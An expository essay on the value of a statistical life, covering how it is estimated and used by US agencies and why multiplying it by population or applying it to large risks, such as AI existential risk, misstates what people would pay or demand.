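# Why the value of a statistical life cannot be multiplied up to price a risk to everyone

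## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount a person will pay for a very small cut in their own risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Governments use it to compare the cost of a safety measure, such as a pollution limit or a new car feature, with the deaths the measure would probably prevent. American agencies put it at roughly $10 million to $15 million. Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens everybody. Pricing such a danger by multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive gives far more than the world owns, and whether that total means anything depends on what the VSL measures.

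The standard illustration comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the VSL. Each person has only answered a question about $100, and nobody has offered $10 million or named a price for their own certain death. The VSL is expressed per death prevented much as a car's speed is expressed per hour, and a car can reach 100 kilometres per hour for a few seconds without covering 100 kilometres.

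People have long misread the term "value of a statistical life" as the price of a person. The EPA once proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk" and quoting it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying, which would make that mistake much less likely. In that unit, $10 million becomes $10.

### From pricing deaths to pricing risks

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists usually valued a death by the earnings it cut off, rather than starting from small risks. Loomes and Sugden (2022), in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, describe the British version, in which the government counted everything the dead person would have produced. On that measure, a pensioner's death cost society nothing. An earlier British measure subtracted what the victim would have consumed, so a pensioner's death counted as a gain.

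Welfare economics had a better test, but it seemed not to work for projects that cause deaths. A project passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. A new road that spoils somebody's view can pass, but one that kills somebody cannot if the analyst waits to see who dies and then asks what payment would compensate that person.

The solution was to ask the question before anyone knows who will die. At that point, each person faces only a small change in their odds of dying, and people trade money for such changes all the time. Loomes and Sugden credit Jacques Drèze with first stating the idea in 1962. In his 1968 paper "The life you save may be your own", Thomas Schelling proposed using it to judge public projects. Michael Jones-Lee developed the first formal theory and published a condensed version in 1974.

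The VSL entered US policy through a dispute over a workplace rule. Viscusi (2015), who took part in it, describes it in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on warning workers about hazards. Its officials thought lives too sacred to value, so they counted lost earnings and medical bills instead. The benefits fell short of the costs, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi recalculated the benefits with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times the earlier figure per death, and the Reagan administration approved the rule. Other agencies then adopted the VSL. Viscusi would like to think that the economics persuaded them, but he grants that they also liked the tenfold increase in measured benefits.

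### Reading the figure from wages and surveys

Most American estimates come from wages. If two jobs differ only in how dangerous they are, the more dangerous one should have to pay more, and the extra pay divided by the extra risk is a VSL. By Viscusi's figures, the average American worker has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying on the job each year, and a VSL of $9 million implies $360 a year in extra pay for that risk. Researchers infer the extra pay statistically, by comparing wages across many jobs and allowing for the other things that make pay differ.

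Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. The EPA bases its official figure on 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys, according to *Appendix B* (2024) of its guidelines for economic analysis. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. All date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA acknowledges that most may contain considerable measurement error and that people's tastes for risk may have changed since.

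The main objection, more basic than scatter, is that there is no evidence of extra pay for dangerous work. The economist Peter Dorman has long argued this, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) writes in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* that he is convinced. Wages depend on so many things that a link between danger and pay may reflect something else, such as skill or unpleasant conditions. Comments beneath Gelman's post, apparently by Dorman, add that pay consistent with a risk premium does not prove that a premium produced it, and that people in dangerous work often persuade themselves that the danger is slight, which would lower the pay they demand.

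Defenders answer that the data have improved. Newer studies use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a full count of American work deaths verified against death certificates and compensation records. Some studies follow the same workers from job to job, which controls for fixed differences between people. One of these, by Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), found no significant difference in VSL between workers who moved to riskier jobs and those who moved to safer ones. Viscusi also corrected for publication bias and arrived at values close to those regulators use. Aldy and Viscusi (2025) still favour labour-market studies over the alternatives, at least for deaths from injury. Other readers of Gelman's post pointed to work on fishing crews and on wages after safety inspections. The reply, again apparently Dorman's, was that a wage premium for Alaskan fishing would be no surprise,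 since the danger is vivid and skilled workers are scarce, but that the study had not separated the danger of bad weather from its unpleasantness.

The newer evidence is strong evidence that dangerous work sometimes pays extra, but much weaker evidence of how much. Following a worker between jobs controls for differences between people but not for differences between jobs, which is where Dorman's complaint about bad weather applies. The way agencies choose studies is also somewhat circular. When the Department of Transportation rebuilt its figure in 2013, it found 15 studies that used the new census and averaged nine of them, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). It dropped two for being implausibly high, one at $36 million. That may well have been sensible, but it means the department's prior view of the right value influenced the result.

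Surveys can estimate the VSL without wage data by asking people directly what they would pay for a lower risk. Britain relies on surveys, according to Viscusi, because wage estimates there have been unstable. Jones-Lee and his colleagues ran a national survey for the UK Department of Transport in the 1980s, described by Loomes and Sugden, that asked what people would pay for a car safety device. One device would cut the driver's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 5, and another from 10 to 8, so the first removed two and a half times as much risk. Yet 34% of respondents offered the same positive sum for both, and 11% offered more for the weaker device. As a result, the weaker device implied a VSL of £2.21 million in 1982 prices and the stronger one £1.21 million. Different question formats in the same survey gave values that differed by a factor of more than 25.

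Many respondents struggled with the numbers. When asked to choose between cutting one risk by 1 in 100,000 and cutting another by 5 in 100,000, 47% chose the smaller cut. Such confusion makes people seem to value each unit of risk less as the cut gets larger, so it can be mistaken for the real decline that economic theory predicts for large risks.

None of this justifies multiplying the VSL by world population. A VSL half or double the official one would halve or double the product, but the objection to multiplying would still apply.

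### The slope of a curve

That objection comes from a short model. A person faces a period, say a year, that can end in two ways:

expected utility = s · u(alive, w) + (1 − s) · u(dead, w)

Here s is the chance of surviving the period, and 1 − s is the baseline risk, the risk of death the person already faces. Wealth, w, is whatever a payment can come out of, which may be one year's income or a lifetime's resources. Utility, u, is a number for how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. The utility of living with wealth w is u(alive, w), and the utility of dying and leaving w behind is u(dead, w). Economists call u(dead, w) bequest utility, and it can rise with wealth because many people care what their families will have to live on. Jones-Lee's theory has the same structure, and Loomes and Sugden stress that its two utility functions describe preferences held before the outcome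 is decided. They don't measure the value of being alive or dead afterwards.

Now let the chance of survival rise by a tiny amount. Expected utility goes up by that amount times the gap between living and dying. Then take a little money away. Expected utility goes down by the sum taken times the usefulness of a dollar. The most the person would pay is the sum at which the loss exactly cancels the gain, and dividing that sum by the change in survival gives

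VSL = [u(alive, w) − u(dead, w)] ÷ [s · u′(alive, w) + (1 − s) · u′(dead, w)]

The numerator is the difference in utility between living and dying. In the denominator, u′ stands for marginal utility, the utility that one more dollar adds. The person might live to spend that dollar or might die and leave it to somebody, so the formula weights each case by its probability. The denominator is therefore the expected marginal utility of money, and dividing by it converts the utility difference into dollars. Richer people tend to have a higher VSL partly because each dollar they give up matters less to them.

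Suppose a person has lifetime resources of $2 million, puts no value on leaving money behind, and has a utility gap of 5. Their utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so one more dollar adds 1/2,000,000 of a unit while they are alive. If survival is nearly certain, the VSL is about 5 divided by 1/2,000,000, or $10 million. Now suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 10,000 and a device removes it completely. The formula gives a price of $1,000.10 for the device, while solving the model exactly gives $999.75. For a risk of this size, the formula overstates the price by 35 cents.

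Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a given reduction in risk. Plotted against the size of the reduction, it forms a curve that starts at zero, and the VSL is the slope of the curve at that point. The shortcut of multiplying the VSL by a risk reduction replaces the curve with a straight line of that slope, which works only while the line stays close to the curve. A change in risk small enough for this is called marginal, and a larger one is called non-marginal. The model still gives a willingness to pay for a non-marginal change, but the VSL alone is not enough to calculate it.

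The model assumes that the curve is smooth at the starting point, so that the slope is the same whether a person is buying or selling a little safety. The selling price, called willingness to accept, is the least the person would take for bearing a stated extra risk. Jones-Lee's first proper survey, of 31 people who were nearly all academics or researchers, gave some reason to doubt this assumption. The median respondent would pay £200 for an extra year of life expectancy but wanted £500 to give one up. The result cannot settle the matter, because the sample was tiny and the assumption concerns changes much smaller than a year of life. American wage data on people who changed jobs favour the assumption.

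### Official values and their limits

Current American figures differ less than the estimates in the studies behind them. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated with values through 2025, gives $14.2 million for that year. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million for risk changes in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The EPA recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Inflation since 2022 explains part of the gap, and the EPA's use of an older set of studies explains some of the rest. Estimates from poorer countries are lower because people with less money pay less for safety. Viscusi reports a median of about $1.4 million across studies of India, compared with $7 million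 for the United States in a review from 2003.

Officials acknowledge that the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to small risks. The EPA describes its policies as making "marginal changes in relatively small risks", and elsewhere gives the usual range as up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The Department of Transportation assumes that someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to avoid a risk five times as large. But it warns that this proportion fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of a year's income, so a constant VSL is "not appropriate for substantially larger risks".

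Those two limits are close together. At $10.7 million per statistical life, a risk of 1 in 1,000 comes to $10,700 a year. The median American wage in Kearsley's tables is $24.43 an hour, or about $51,000 for a full year's work, so the payment would take about a fifth of a median worker's pre-tax pay. By the Department of Transportation's test, the assumption that payment rises in proportion to risk is already in doubt at the top of the EPA's range, and 1 in 1,000 is far below the probabilities of extinction that people discuss.

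The EPA has since stopped using the figure in one of the areas where it mattered most. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) reports that the agency released its analysis of a gas turbine rule on 12 January 2026. In that analysis, the EPA (2026) announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including the deaths avoided, though it would still count the emissions. The EPA itself says these benefits had made up most or all of the monetised gains from many air regulations. Newsday reports that under President Biden the agency had expected a single rule on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and to yield as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

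The EPA's stated reason is false precision. Its officials object to assigning one average benefit to every ton of pollution wherever it falls, and they doubt the evidence on health effects where the air is already fairly clean. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, calls the agency's claims unsubstantiated. Most of this dispute concerns how many deaths a ton of pollution causes. The price per death comes up once, in a list of uncertainties, and the EPA's page setting its default VSL was still in place after an update two weeks later. Uncertainty about the number of deaths is a good reason to publish a range rather than leave the entry blank, because the costs to industry still appear in dollars while a blank adds nothing to the benefits.

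A regulator weighing a rule on turbines or car roofs can assume that the risk to each person is small and that nearly everyone will survive, with incomes to pay from and families to leave money to. It is less clear what the VSL measures when the risk is large and widespread.

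## What people would pay to remove larger risks

People will pay more to remove a larger risk, but the payment grows more slowly than the risk. Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, concluded that there is "no unique value per life saved", because the payment depends on the size of the reduction and on the person's initial risk. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* reports that public health analysts nevertheless usually apply the VSL rule, which multiplies the VSL by the expected number of deaths avoided. In *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, part of their work for the World Bank's Healthy Longevity Initiative, Chang, Stevens and colleagues instead let the value of each further cut in risk decline.

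### Why the price of safety falls as people buy more

Somebody who faces a 10% risk of death and pays to remove it one percentage point at a time gets poorer with each purchase. This wealth effect has two parts. Each further dollar they give up lowers their utility more, because the money for the first point might come out of holidays but the money for the fifth comes out of rent. They also have a slightly less comfortable life to protect.

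They are also more likely to live to spend whatever money they have left, so they give it up less readily. This risk effect is strongest for people who put no value on leaving money behind, and it disappears for people who value a dollar left to their family as much as a dollar they spend.

Both effects lower the price, but for most people the wealth effect matters far more. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that the risk effect can never reduce the VSL to less than its original value times the ratio of the old survival chance to the new one. If somebody's survival chance rises from 99% to 100%, their VSL falls by at most 1%. The wealth effect depends on the wealth elasticity of the VSL (ε), which is the percentage change in the VSL when wealth changes by 1%. Somebody who has spent half their wealth has half their original VSL if ε is 1, and a quarter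 of it if ε is 2.

### A formula for the payment

To put a number on the payment, one has to assume something about how quickly money loses its usefulness as people get richer. Relative risk aversion (θ) measures this. When θ is 1, doubling somebody's wealth halves the usefulness of one more dollar, and when θ is 2, doubling it cuts the usefulness to a quarter. Estimates run from about 1 to above 5, according to Hammitt. A θ of 2 keeps the algebra short. Suppose also that the person has no bequest utility, so the utility of dying is zero, and that the utility of living with wealth w is

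u(alive, w) = A − 1/w

where the constant A sets how much better living is than dying. One more dollar then adds 1/w² of utility. For somebody almost certain to survive, the VSL is therefore (A − 1/w) ÷ (1/w²). If v is the VSL divided by wealth, this means that A − 1/w equals v/w.

Now suppose the person faces a risk p of dying, and let C be the most they would pay to remove all of it. At that price, surviving for certain with less money is exactly as good as keeping the money and running the risk:

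A − 1/(w − C) = (1 − p)(A − 1/w)

Putting v/w in place of A − 1/w and rearranging gives

1/(w − C) = (1 + pv)/w

The person therefore keeps w/(1 + pv) and pays the rest:

share of wealth paid = pv/(1 + pv)

The VSL rule puts the payment at a share pv of a person's wealth, which is too high by a factor of 1 + pv. If the rule gives 5% of their wealth, it overstates the payment by 5%, and if it gives half, it overstates the payment by half. If it gives all of their wealth, the true payment is half of their wealth. The size of the risk affects the percentage error only through pv.

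*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) derives the same curve for a population that gives up part of one year's consumption to avoid a deadly epidemic. In the paper's main case, the straight-line calculation gives 70.5% of the year's consumption, and the curve lowers this to 41.3% (0.705 / 1.705).

The person in the earlier example has lifetime resources of $2 million and a VSL of $10 million, so v is 5. The table shows the most this person would pay to remove risks of different sizes when θ is 2. For comparison, it also shows the amounts under the logarithmic utility used earlier (θ = 1), for which the share paid is 1 − e^(−pv). The figures illustrate the model and are not estimates from any study.

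| Risk removed | VSL rule | Payment, θ = 2 | Payment, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $98,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $787,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.43 million | $1.84 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.67 million | $1.99 million |

For a 1% risk, the rule is a reasonable approximation. For a 10% risk, it gives one and a half times the payment with θ at 2, and for a 50% risk, it gives two and a half times all the money the person will ever have.

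In the 10% case, one of the two effects is also much larger than the other. Suppose the person pays to remove the risk in very small steps. They would pay for the first step at a rate of $11.1 million per death prevented, a little above their usual VSL because they have only a 90% chance of living to use the money. They would pay for the last step at a rate of $4 million. Their improved odds of survival account for the drop from $11.1 million to $10 million, and the $667,000 they have spent by then accounts for the further drop to $4 million.

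The bottom row is less reliable than the others. Somebody certain to die would pay $1.67 million and keep $333,000, because under these assumptions life on $333,000 is as good as death. Over 40 years that comes to about $8,300 a year. Most of the world's people live on less, and they don't regard their lives as worthless. The implausible figure comes from assuming that θ stays at 2 all the way down to poverty. With logarithmic utility, the person would keep only about $13,500 for a whole lifetime and pay the rest. The exact payment for removing a very large risk therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed, but the payment can't exceed $2 million, whatever the curve's shape there.

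Because of the curve, researchers also underestimate the VSL if they divide what people would pay for a large cut in risk by the size of the cut. They might ask about a larger risk, such as 1 in 100, because survey respondents struggle with tiny ones. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, tested this method on simulated people whose true VSL they knew. Their estimates were 30% to 37% too low, depending on how risk-averse they made the simulated people. They recovered the right figure by also using information on how payments changed with income and baseline risk.

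### Hammitt's calculation for a typical household

Hammitt avoids choosing a utility function. He starts from the VSL and lets the wealth and risk effects shrink it continuously as the person buys more safety. Adding up the payments gives a formula that needs only the starting chance of survival (s), the increase in that chance (δ), the VSL divided by wealth (v) and the wealth elasticity (ε). With the terms rearranged so that wealth enters only through v, the share of wealth the person keeps is

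(1 + δ/s)^(−sv) when ε = 1

[1 + (ε − 1) · sv · ln(1 + δ/s)]^(−1/(ε − 1)) for any other ε

For small risks, sv · ln(1 + δ/s) is almost equal to δv, the share of wealth people would pay under the VSL rule, so with ε at 2 the formula gives nearly the same answer as pv/(1 + pv). Hammitt also assumes that an extra dollar left at death has no value. This makes the risk effect as strong as possible, so people who care about their heirs would pay more than the formula gives.

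He applies it to somebody with a VSL of $10 million, a 1% chance of dying within the year and wealth of $60,000, which is roughly the median annual income of an American household.

| Cut in risk | VSL rule | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

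With ε at 1, removing the whole 1-in-100 risk is worth $48,600, rather than the $100,000 obtained by multiplying the VSL by the risk. In the row above, paying for a cut of 1 in 1,000 already takes 15% of the household's wealth, yet the household still pays $9.2 million per death prevented, only 8% below the VSL. Hammitt concludes that the VSL remains a good approximation until the payment takes a substantial share of the available money. After that, the rate per death prevented drops quickly because there is little money left to spend.

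That conclusion depends on ε, and most estimates of ε look too low for the simple model used here. Hammitt reports that surveys usually put the income elasticity below 1 and often below 0.5, while reviews of wage studies put it at roughly 0.5 to 1. A few studies give much higher values, including 3.0 for the Chinese city of Chengdu as incomes rose between 2005 and 2016. The model requires ε to be larger than θ, and few estimates of θ are below 1. For the person with $2 million and θ at 2, ε starts at 2.2. Hammitt mentions that ε need not exceed θ once people can change how much they work.

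If ε is about 1, people would pay more for large cuts in risk than the θ = 2 formula implies, and the logarithmic column in the first table is closer to the truth. But the estimates mostly come from comparing richer people with poorer people, or a country with itself some years later. The formula depends on how one household's priorities change as its payment takes it from $60,000 down to $11,400. Someone who has always been poor has a cheaper flat and no car loan, but a household that has just paid $48,600 still has its old commitments, so the elasticity that matters for large payments could easily be higher than the published estimates.

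Hammitt himself doubts that people would make the larger payments. American households with incomes around $62,000 spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing, $9,400 on transport and $7,200 on food. He thinks such a household might conceivably pay $9,000 to cut its risk by 1 in 1,000, but finds a payment of $48,000 to remove the whole 1-in-100 risk implausible. That would leave $11,400, which is less than the household spends on housing.

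Hammitt offers two explanations. The first is that people may divide their spending into separate mental budgets and refuse to move money between them. A household that sets aside a fifth of its income for health and safety will never pay more than that fifth, even for a very large cut in risk. Relative to that smaller budget, the elasticity is five times the usual estimate, and payments level off much earlier. The second is that the model may be right, and people really would spend nearly everything they have to remove a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. In support, Hammitt cites research attributing more than 60% of personal bankruptcies in the United States to medical spending.

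The bankruptcies are weak evidence because many patients run up bills without agreeing to a price, and some are gravely ill, which changes what their money is worth to them. The household budgets seem to be better evidence, at least about what people could pay within a year. The disagreement is over whether people would pay at most a fifth of their money or almost all of it, and the VSL rule fails in both cases.

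The table leaves out the increase in other risks when people pay to remove one, since that money can't be spent on a doctor's visit or better tyres. Hammitt cites an estimate by Viscusi that people spend about a tenth of any extra income on reducing their risk of death. By that estimate, someone who paid the most they would to remove one risk would lose about a tenth of the benefit through greater exposure to other risks, and probably more if the payment were large.

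### A year's income or a lifetime's

For the same 1% risk, one table gives about $95,000 and the other $48,600. The choice of formula explains little of this gap, since Hammitt's formula with ε at 1 gives about $97,000 for somebody with $2 million. The gap arises because the person with the higher figure can draw on a lifetime's resources and the other on about a year's income.

*Your Money or Your Life* (Smith and Keeney, 2005) takes the lifetime view. Its example is Jack, a 30-year-old professor who starts on $60,000 a year, may get tenure, and retires at 65. He can save or borrow at 2% interest after inflation, so his spending in any year is limited by his lifetime income rather than that year's salary. Thirty-five years of $60,000, discounted at 2%, is worth about $1.5 million today. The θ = 2 formula implies that Jack would pay about $94,000 to remove a 1% risk of death if he could draw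 on that whole sum, and $37,500 if he could draw only on this year's salary.

The choice also changes the risk at which the VSL rule becomes inaccurate. With θ at 2, the rule overstates the payment by a tenth when pv reaches 0.1. For a VSL of $10 million, that happens at a risk of 2% if the base is $2 million of lifetime resources, and at 6 in 10,000 if it is $60,000 of annual income. The first risk is more than thirty times the second, so there is no single size of risk at which the VSL becomes inaccurate. This explains why the Department of Transportation ties its warning to the share of a year's income that a payment would take.

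The right measure of wealth depends mainly on how often people have to pay. Hammitt points out that people can use savings to pay for protection from a hazard that comes once, such as a pandemic, but have to use income for a permanent hazard such as air pollution. Paying $95,000 every year to remove a new 1% risk would use up $2 million in 21 years, so comparing one year's risk with lifetime resources greatly overstates people's ability to pay. For a continuing risk, the analyst has to either assume that the payment comes from annual income or add up all the years of risk and compare the total with lifetime resources.

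Even for a single payment, few people can get at their lifetime resources. Hammitt puts the median wealth of American households at about $95,000, or $30,000 excluding their homes. The rest of their lifetime resources is mostly future pay, which banks are reluctant to lend against. Smith and Keeney put no limit on borrowing, and argue that a limit would seldom matter to somebody like Jack, who earns early and saves for retirement. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary spending, but much less so for a $94,000 bill at the age of 30.

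A government can ease the problem by borrowing on its citizens' behalf and collecting the money over many years. Hall and colleagues expect that this would give an answer between their figures of 41.3% and 70.5%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, similarly calculates that a payment of $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk is more than a year's output per person, but roughly 5% of output a year if the danger is spread over two decades. Even with borrowing, though, someone who will earn $2 million over a lifetime cannot pay $10 million.

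### When somebody is likely to die anyway

A high baseline risk raises willingness to pay. Somebody who will probably die soon has little use for their money, so they will readily spend it on a better chance of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, named this the dead-anyway effect. It is the reverse of the risk effect, in which better odds of survival lower the VSL. If a person gets no utility from leaving a bequest, their VSL is its usual value divided by their chance of survival. A VSL of $10 million becomes $20 million for somebody with a 50% chance of living and $100 million for somebody with a 10% chance.

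These are still prices for very small cuts in risk, and a person's wealth still limits what they can pay for large ones. With a 50% chance of surviving the year and ε at 1, Hammitt's household would pay $57,700 out of $60,000 to raise that chance by 1 in 100, and almost all of the $60,000 to raise it by 1 in 10.

Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with Russian roulette. People asked about a six-chamber revolver tend to think that removing the only bullet is worth more than reducing four bullets to three. But each change cuts the chance of death by one in six, and a rational person would pay more when facing four bullets, because they would still have a one-in-two chance of dying after paying. For the person with $2 million and θ at 2, removing the only bullet is worth about $909,000, while removing one of four is worth $1.25 million.

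With six bullets, death is certain. Someone who has no interest in leaving money behind would pay $1.67 million for a complete cure, and the same amount for a treatment that works one time in a hundred, because the money is useless to them if they die. The amount they would pay therefore doesn't show how much good the treatment does.

The wealth effect and the dead-anyway effect therefore compete when a risk falls on a few people. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare 100 people who each face a 1% risk of death with one person who is certain to die, so that one death is expected in either case. In their example, if a treatment removes a quarter of the risk, the 100 people would together pay more than the one person, who quickly runs out of money. If it removes only a tenth, the one person would pay more. They note that a community might give $1 million to clean up a waste dump that causes a tenth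 of an expected death, but a typical person facing that 10% risk alone would hardly pay as much.

Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that the dead-anyway effect can reverse for a person who supports a family. The family loses that person's salary when they die, so a dollar may be needed more after the death than before it. A higher risk of death then makes the person more reluctant to spend, and their VSL falls. Life insurance would help by giving the family money after the death, but Breyer and Felder find that the reversal can occur even with perfect insurance. They also find that VSL rises with risk for people with no heirs to provide for, whatever the insurance market is like. The calculations above, which leave out bequests, therefore fit a single person better than a parent with young children.

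### Whether public spending should follow the higher figure

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a government should not count the dead-anyway increase. A dying patient spends freely because money has lost its value to them, but the taxpayers who fund a hospital still have a use for theirs. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before learning who will fall ill. If everybody were equally wealthy, they would want each public dollar to go where it prevents the most deaths, regardless of how much danger the recipient was in. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore weight each person's willingness to pay by how much that person can still expect to benefit from money, relative to the average. For the patient with a 50% chance of survival and no heirs, this cuts the figure from $20 million back to $10 million.

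They add that the wealth effect matters less here too, because the patient isn't paying. A thousand taxpayers can fund one expensive operation without any of them becoming much poorer. That depends on payers far outnumbering patients, which isn't true of a danger that everybody faces at once.

In *Risk of Death*, Porat and Tabbach (2010) describe a seriously ill man with $4 million and no family, who spends $500,000 on an operation that raises his chance of survival from 40% to 50%. Since he still has a 50% chance of dying, the operation costs him, on average, only $250,000 that he would have lived to use. Society gives up the full $500,000, because someone else would have inherited whatever he left. He also wants to live partly to enjoy his fortune, which others could enjoy in his place. If he values life itself, apart from the spending, at $1 million, the social value of the 10-point improvement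 is $100,000 by their calculation, but he would be willing to pay as much as $1 million for it.

This second step goes further than Pratt and Zeckhauser, who would remove the dead-anyway effect but still count the fact that wealth makes life more enjoyable. Porat and Tabbach would take wealth out of the calculation altogether. Both arguments about the man's money assume that somebody outlives him to use it.

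Other economists draw the opposite conclusion from the same effect. In a 2010 paper quoted by Porat and Tabbach, Philipson, Becker, Goldman and Murphy argue that standard methods undervalue care near the end of life, partly because patients give up so little by spending then. This explains well why dying people spend so much of their own money, and may be a reason to let them. But it is a poor reason to spend other people's money, because a patient's closeness to death doesn't make money any less useful to taxpayers.

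## What people would have to be paid to accept larger risks

People who are paid to bear a risk get richer with each payment, so each further dollar is worth less to them and they want more dollars for the next percentage point of risk. They therefore demand more than the VSL rule predicts, whereas people who pay to remove a risk get poorer as they pay and so offer less than it predicts. Viscusi (2019), in *Risk guideposts for a safer society*, notes that for a large change in risk, values taken from small changes overstate what people will pay for a decrease and understate what they will accept for an increase. The understatement can be much larger, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for.

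### The price of bearing a risk

Take the same person as before, with lifetime resources of $2 million, a VSL of $10 million, θ at 2 and no interest in leaving money behind. A company wants to expose them to a new risk p of dying and offers a sum C in advance. The least they would take is the sum that makes the richer, riskier life exactly as good as the one they have now:

(1 − p)(A − 1/(w + C)) = A − 1/w

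As before, A − 1/w equals v/w, which makes A equal to (1 + v)/w. Substituting these and rearranging gives

w + C = w(1 − p)/(1 − (1 + v)p)

and therefore

payment demanded as a share of wealth = pv/(1 − (1 + v)p)

The VSL rule gives pv. The demand is larger because the formula divides by a number smaller than 1, which shrinks as the risk grows. The table compares the demand with what the same person would pay to avoid the same risk. The last column uses logarithmic utility (θ = 1). These figures, like the earlier ones for this person, illustrate the model and are not from a study.

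| Risk | VSL rule | Would pay to avoid it, θ = 2 | Would demand to bear it, θ = 2 | Would demand to bear it, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 | $104,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $714,000 | $602,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million | $1.49 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $857,000 | $15 million | $2.83 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.43 million | no sum is enough | $295 million |

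At a 1% risk, the rule still approximates both sums fairly well. At a 15% risk with θ = 2, the person would demand ten times what the rule gives. At a risk of 1 in 6, the divisor reaches zero, and no payment would persuade them to accept that risk or a larger one.

Suppose the company buys the 10% risk in very small steps. It pays $10 million per expected death for the first step and $62.5 million for the last. By the last step the person has $4.5 million, and an extra dollar adds only about a fifth as much utility as it did at the start. That alone would raise the rate to about $51 million. They also have a better life to lose, which raises it to $56 million, and the rest of the increase comes from the nearly 10% chance that they won't live to spend the money. The wealth and risk effects both raise the price here, whereas they lower it when people buy safety.

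Choosing whether to measure wealth by the year or over a lifetime is easier when people are paid to accept a risk than when they pay to avoid one. A household that could never borrow $95,000 against its future pay could easily put $106,000 in the bank and spend it over twenty years. So lifetime resources are usually the right base for a single payment.

### Why some risks have no price

Hammitt's lecture slides, *Valuing Health Risks*, put a question mark after the suggestion that people's demands could be infinite. In the model, the answer depends on whether utility has a ceiling. With θ at 2, utility is A − 1/w, which approaches A as wealth grows but never exceeds it. On a scale where death is 0 and life with unlimited wealth is 6, the person's present life is 5. A 1-in-6 chance of death with unlimited wealth for the survivor is also worth 5 on average, so even unlimited wealth would only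 just compensate them for that risk, and no amount of money would compensate them for a larger one.

For any θ above 1, the limit is

largest risk a payment can offset = 1/(1 + (θ − 1)v)

| VSL divided by wealth (v) | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 5 | 29% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

A higher θ lowers the limit because extra money stops improving life sooner. A higher v lowers it because money can add less compared with what the person already gets from being alive. Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, criticised early models for counting only what people consume, and showed that people who get more from activities that cost nothing put a higher value on their lives. Such people have a higher v, so their limit is lower.

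When θ is exactly 1, utility rises with the logarithm of wealth and has no upper limit. The payment demanded, as a share of wealth, is e^(pv/(1 − p)) − 1, which is finite for every risk short of certain death but soon becomes absurdly large. The person with $2 million would want $295 million to accept a 50% risk and about $970 trillion to accept an 80% risk. *Measures, Risk, Death, and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the payment can't exceed the wealth of the whole Earth. If the company had $10 billion to spend on this one person, it could pay them to accept a risk of about 63%.

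So whether a limit exists in theory depends on how much people would enjoy fortunes that nobody has ever had, and no survey is likely to settle that. But for a 10% risk, the payment people would demand exceeds the VSL rule's figure by about 50% when θ is 1 and by 150% when θ is 2, so the rule understates the payment whether or not a limit exists.

Leaving money to a family can raise the limit a good deal. If dying and leaving an unlimited fortune were worth 3 to the person on the scale above, rather than 0, the limit would double from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3. If it were worth more than 5, the person would accept certain death for a large enough inheritance. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, concedes this point, which Jones-Lee had made against the philosopher John Broome, but doubts that the wish to leave money often outweighs the wish to live. A parent may feel that supporting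 a family mostly means being there for it.

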